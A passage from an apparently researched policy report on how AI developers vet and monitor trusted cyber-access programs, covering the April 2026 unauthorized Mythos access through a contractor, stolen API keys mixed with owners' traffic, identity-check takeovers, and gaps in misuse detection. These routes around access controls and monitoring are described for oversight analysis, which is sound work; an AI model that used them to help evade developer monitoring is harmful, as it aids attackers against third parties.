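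In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) reported that an approved CVP account still received help in a prohibited category. The post includes no reply from Anthropic.

Two of Anthropic's cases suggest how a dishonest applicant might look respectable, since genuine security work is good evidence of skill but weaker evidence of honesty. An attacker linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had also broken into and extorted. In a separate espionage operation run by Chinese speakers, one member had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another for an offensive operations job. Anthropic does not suggest that either person had applied to the CVP. But a testing firm can support its application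 for Red Team Access with a recent CVE credit, which people with these skills might be able to earn.

### The April 2026 Mythos case

In the best-documented case of unauthorized access, the users were never approved participants. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes the forum as a Discord channel whose members gather information about unreleased AI models. The group got in through the environment of a third-party Anthropic contractor, and one of the contractor's employees appears to have helped.

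The group had the model for at least two weeks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the group had used Mythos continuously since the launch and still had access. When its access ended does not appear to be public. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had not yet received the model.

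The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it had access. The evidence about what it did with that access is weaker. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's unnamed source said the group used Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity. The group reportedly said its motive was curiosity. Both claims may be true, but a group that had used the model to attack someone would also have had reason to make them.

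Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Mythos "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. According to The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System*, Anthropic had not confirmed how widely or for how long the unauthorized users had used the system, or whether they had found any vulnerabilities.

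No outcome of the investigation appears to be public. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* describes it as under way, as does *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group* (Harris, 2026), published five weeks after Bloomberg's story. Anthropic left the episode out of the cyber cases in its September threat report, possibly because it found no malicious use. The report is therefore not a full record of unauthorized access.

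The case is better evidence about how well Anthropic detects unauthorized use than about how well it vets participants, since the group never applied. Anthropic's statement refers to "a report", which suggests that the company learned of the group from Bloomberg, although an internal inquiry might already have begun. If the group really used Mythos for harmless tasks, monitoring for attacks would have found little. Anthropic would have needed to notice who was using the model rather than what they asked.

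David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". Lindner thought thousands of people across the roughly 40 companies in the program probably had access. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but this was a guess based on how easily the Discord group got in. Anthropic's later seat limits reduce the number of people at each participant who could leak access. The limits would not have prevented this case, because the group got in through an Anthropic contractor, not a participant.

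### Attempts by other outsiders

Anthropic reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programs. It describes one Russian-speaking criminal operation that stole AI keys from a vendor and then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The attackers tried more than a dozen ways to get a pre-release Claude model, but none worked.

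Attackers have had more success with stolen keys to ordinary models. Attackers linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and breached at least 14 of 42 targets, mixing the campaign's requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners. In both cases, the keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

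Anthropic warns that when someone uses a stolen key, the activity appears to come from the key's owner. It does not say whether any of the owners were CVP participants. If a thief used a key stolen from the invented firm's Daybreak project, the attack would look in OpenAI's logs like a penetration tester going out of scope, and it would be wrong to count it as abuse by a participant.

The same uncertainty affects identity checks. The Russian-speaking operation also found ways to defeat identity verification at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and to take over sessions that real people had verified. Anthropic does not report that anyone has done this to a trusted access program. If someone did, the developer's records would identify a victim as the approved participant.

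### OpenAI's verification error

The clearest enforcement action OpenAI has published is its removal of some individual Daybreak Blue approvals after its own verification error. According to users' forum posts, this happened in August.

OpenAI revoked access when it corrected the error, so the faulty process had probably let people through without a complete check. If so, an unknown number of people used Daybreak Blue for a time without valid verification, though some of them may have been eligible. OpenAI does not say whether it reviewed how they had used it. The danger was probably modest, because in OpenAI's launch test Blue completed only a slightly larger share of advanced attack requests than the general model did.

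The correction still burdened honest researchers, because OpenAI reviews the new applications under its current requirements, which may be stricter than those the researchers originally met. Participants whose access had not changed did not have to verify again.

OpenAI's page does not give the number of individuals who lost approval for missing the October deadline for security keys. It mentions revocation notices that concern "a different eligibility or policy decision", so OpenAI has at least prepared for removals on policy grounds. There is no public information on whether it has made any.

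A bank that learns its testing firm once lost Daybreak access should therefore ask to see the notice. The firm could have lost approval over a missing key, an error by OpenAI or an attack on a third party's server, and only the attack should worry the bank much.

### The June 2026 withdrawals

In June, users lost access to Anthropic's newest models for reasons unrelated to their conduct. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Anthropic unveiled Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then took them offline within days to comply with a Trump administration directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, on 26 June, the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fable 5 was still unavailable, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer of the two.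 The government later lifted the remaining restrictions.

Officials worried that criminals could use Mythos's ability to find software flaws to attack important networks. The reported reasons for the action did not include misuse by any participant. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest models, without a law or a process.

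OpenAI's customers faced a similar limit on 26 June, when the company restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol model, at the administration's request, to roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI called this step temporary and wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. The restriction delayed the model's release rather than withdrawing it, but it meant that OpenAI's own vetting was not enough to get a customer access.

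The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect US government networks, was among those affected. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports, citing two unnamed people, that some NSA analysts learned on Friday 19 June that they would lose access to Mythos 5. One of the two said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under previous arrangements.

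Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". An unnamed US official later told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the NSA's work with the model was a red-team exercise on internal networks. The official added that the red teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

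It is less certain exactly why parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. Defense One attributes the loss to the export controls. The headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, connects it to Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Neither explanation involves wrongdoing by the NSA's testers.

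A private testing firm could have suffered in the same way. If the regional bank had scheduled a two-week test with Mythos 5, starting on the day Anthropic withdrew it, the model would have been unavailable for the entire test. Even after 26 June, the firm would have had access only if it belonged to the small group that the government allowed. Appealing to Anthropic would have been pointless, because Anthropic had not made the decision and no one had accused the firm of anything.

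### Why the silence is hard to read

Misuse by participants may be rare or absent. Developers check who applicants are, and a security firm that attacked a third party would risk prosecution and the loss of its contracts and reputation. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos up to August, which supports this explanation, at least for those models and that period.

Abuse may also be going undetected. Anthropic acknowledges that in one Chinese surveillance operation, Claude complied across many sessions without intervention. It also lists abuse of zero data retention among the ways state-linked biology researchers avoided its controls. Detection should be even harder in a trusted access program, because developers expect approved penetration testers to request exploits.

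A developer that catches a participant misusing access may deal with it privately. Anthropic shares what it learns from investigations with authorities and other companies. In one case, OpenAI told Anthropic about suspicious people who had returned to OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic then found and removed an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Anthropic chose to make that exchange public. The companies could warn each other about a dishonest testing firm in the same way without outsiders hearing of it.

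A published case might already involve a CVP participant. Anthropic identifies the groups in its threat report by code number and names the model families they used, but it doesn't disclose what kind of access each account had, so readers can't tell whether an Opus account had CVP approval.

The lack of published cases proves little, as a rough calculation shows. At the rates in the earlier illustration of flags and human review, a program with 2,000 participants would have 10 abusers, and the developer would remove about eight. If each removal has the same independent chance *p* of becoming a published case that names the program, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)⁸.

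| Chance that a removal becomes a published case | Chance that outsiders hear of none of the eight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 30% | 6% |

The first row may be the most realistic. Anthropic describes six groups in the cyber section of its September report, and its earlier analysis covered 832 banned accounts. The two documents cover different periods, and one group can have many accounts, so the comparison gives only an order of magnitude. If the share of removals made public is near 1 percent, an absence of public reports is almost as likely after eight removals as after none.

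The share could be higher, because Anthropic chooses its "most notable and novel" cases and a participant who abused their access would be notable. But Anthropic also has a reason to leave out such a case, because having approved the abuser would be embarrassing.

### Figures that would help

The following figures would separate the explanations.

| Figure | What it would help settle |
|---|---|
| Approved and active participants in each tier | How many abusers one might expect |
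| Removals by reason: misuse, stolen credentials, eligibility or government order | Whether misuse is absent or handled privately |
| Share of staged misuse that monitoring catches | Whether misuse goes undetected |
| How each confirmed case came to light | Whether developers depend on tips and journalists |
| Time from the first misuse to suspension | How much an abuser can do before being stopped |
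| Published cases that involved program access | Whether threat reports leave out the program |
| Appeals that succeed | How many removals for misuse were mistakes |

OpenAI has published part of the first figure, the number of approved organizations. The most useful addition would be the number of removals together with the results of staged tests. Suppose a developer reported that it had removed nobody for misuse, and an outside team had staged 50 attacks on simulated targets from approved accounts. The absence of removals would be reassuring if the developer's monitoring had caught 45 of those attacks, but would mean almost nothing if it had caught five.

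Neither company appears to have published a reason for withholding these figures. One reason may be that publishing them could help people get around the companies' checks. That concern would also fit how they handle related information. OpenAI does not disclose the details of failed identity checks, and Anthropic reported how a network of fraudulent dating apps evaded app-store reviews directly to Apple and Google. The companies may also want to protect customers' confidentiality and criminal investigations, and to avoid bad publicity. Specialized Access may have so few participants that reporting even one removal would let others guess which organization it was.

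These reasons justify withholding some figures. A detection rate for each kind of misuse would show an attacker which kind to choose. A yearly count of removals by broad reason would reveal very little, and a developer could combine small tiers or report small counts as "fewer than five". Anthropic has released a detailed analysis of 832 banned accounts. In the next one, it could state how many had CVP approval without disclosing how it caught them.
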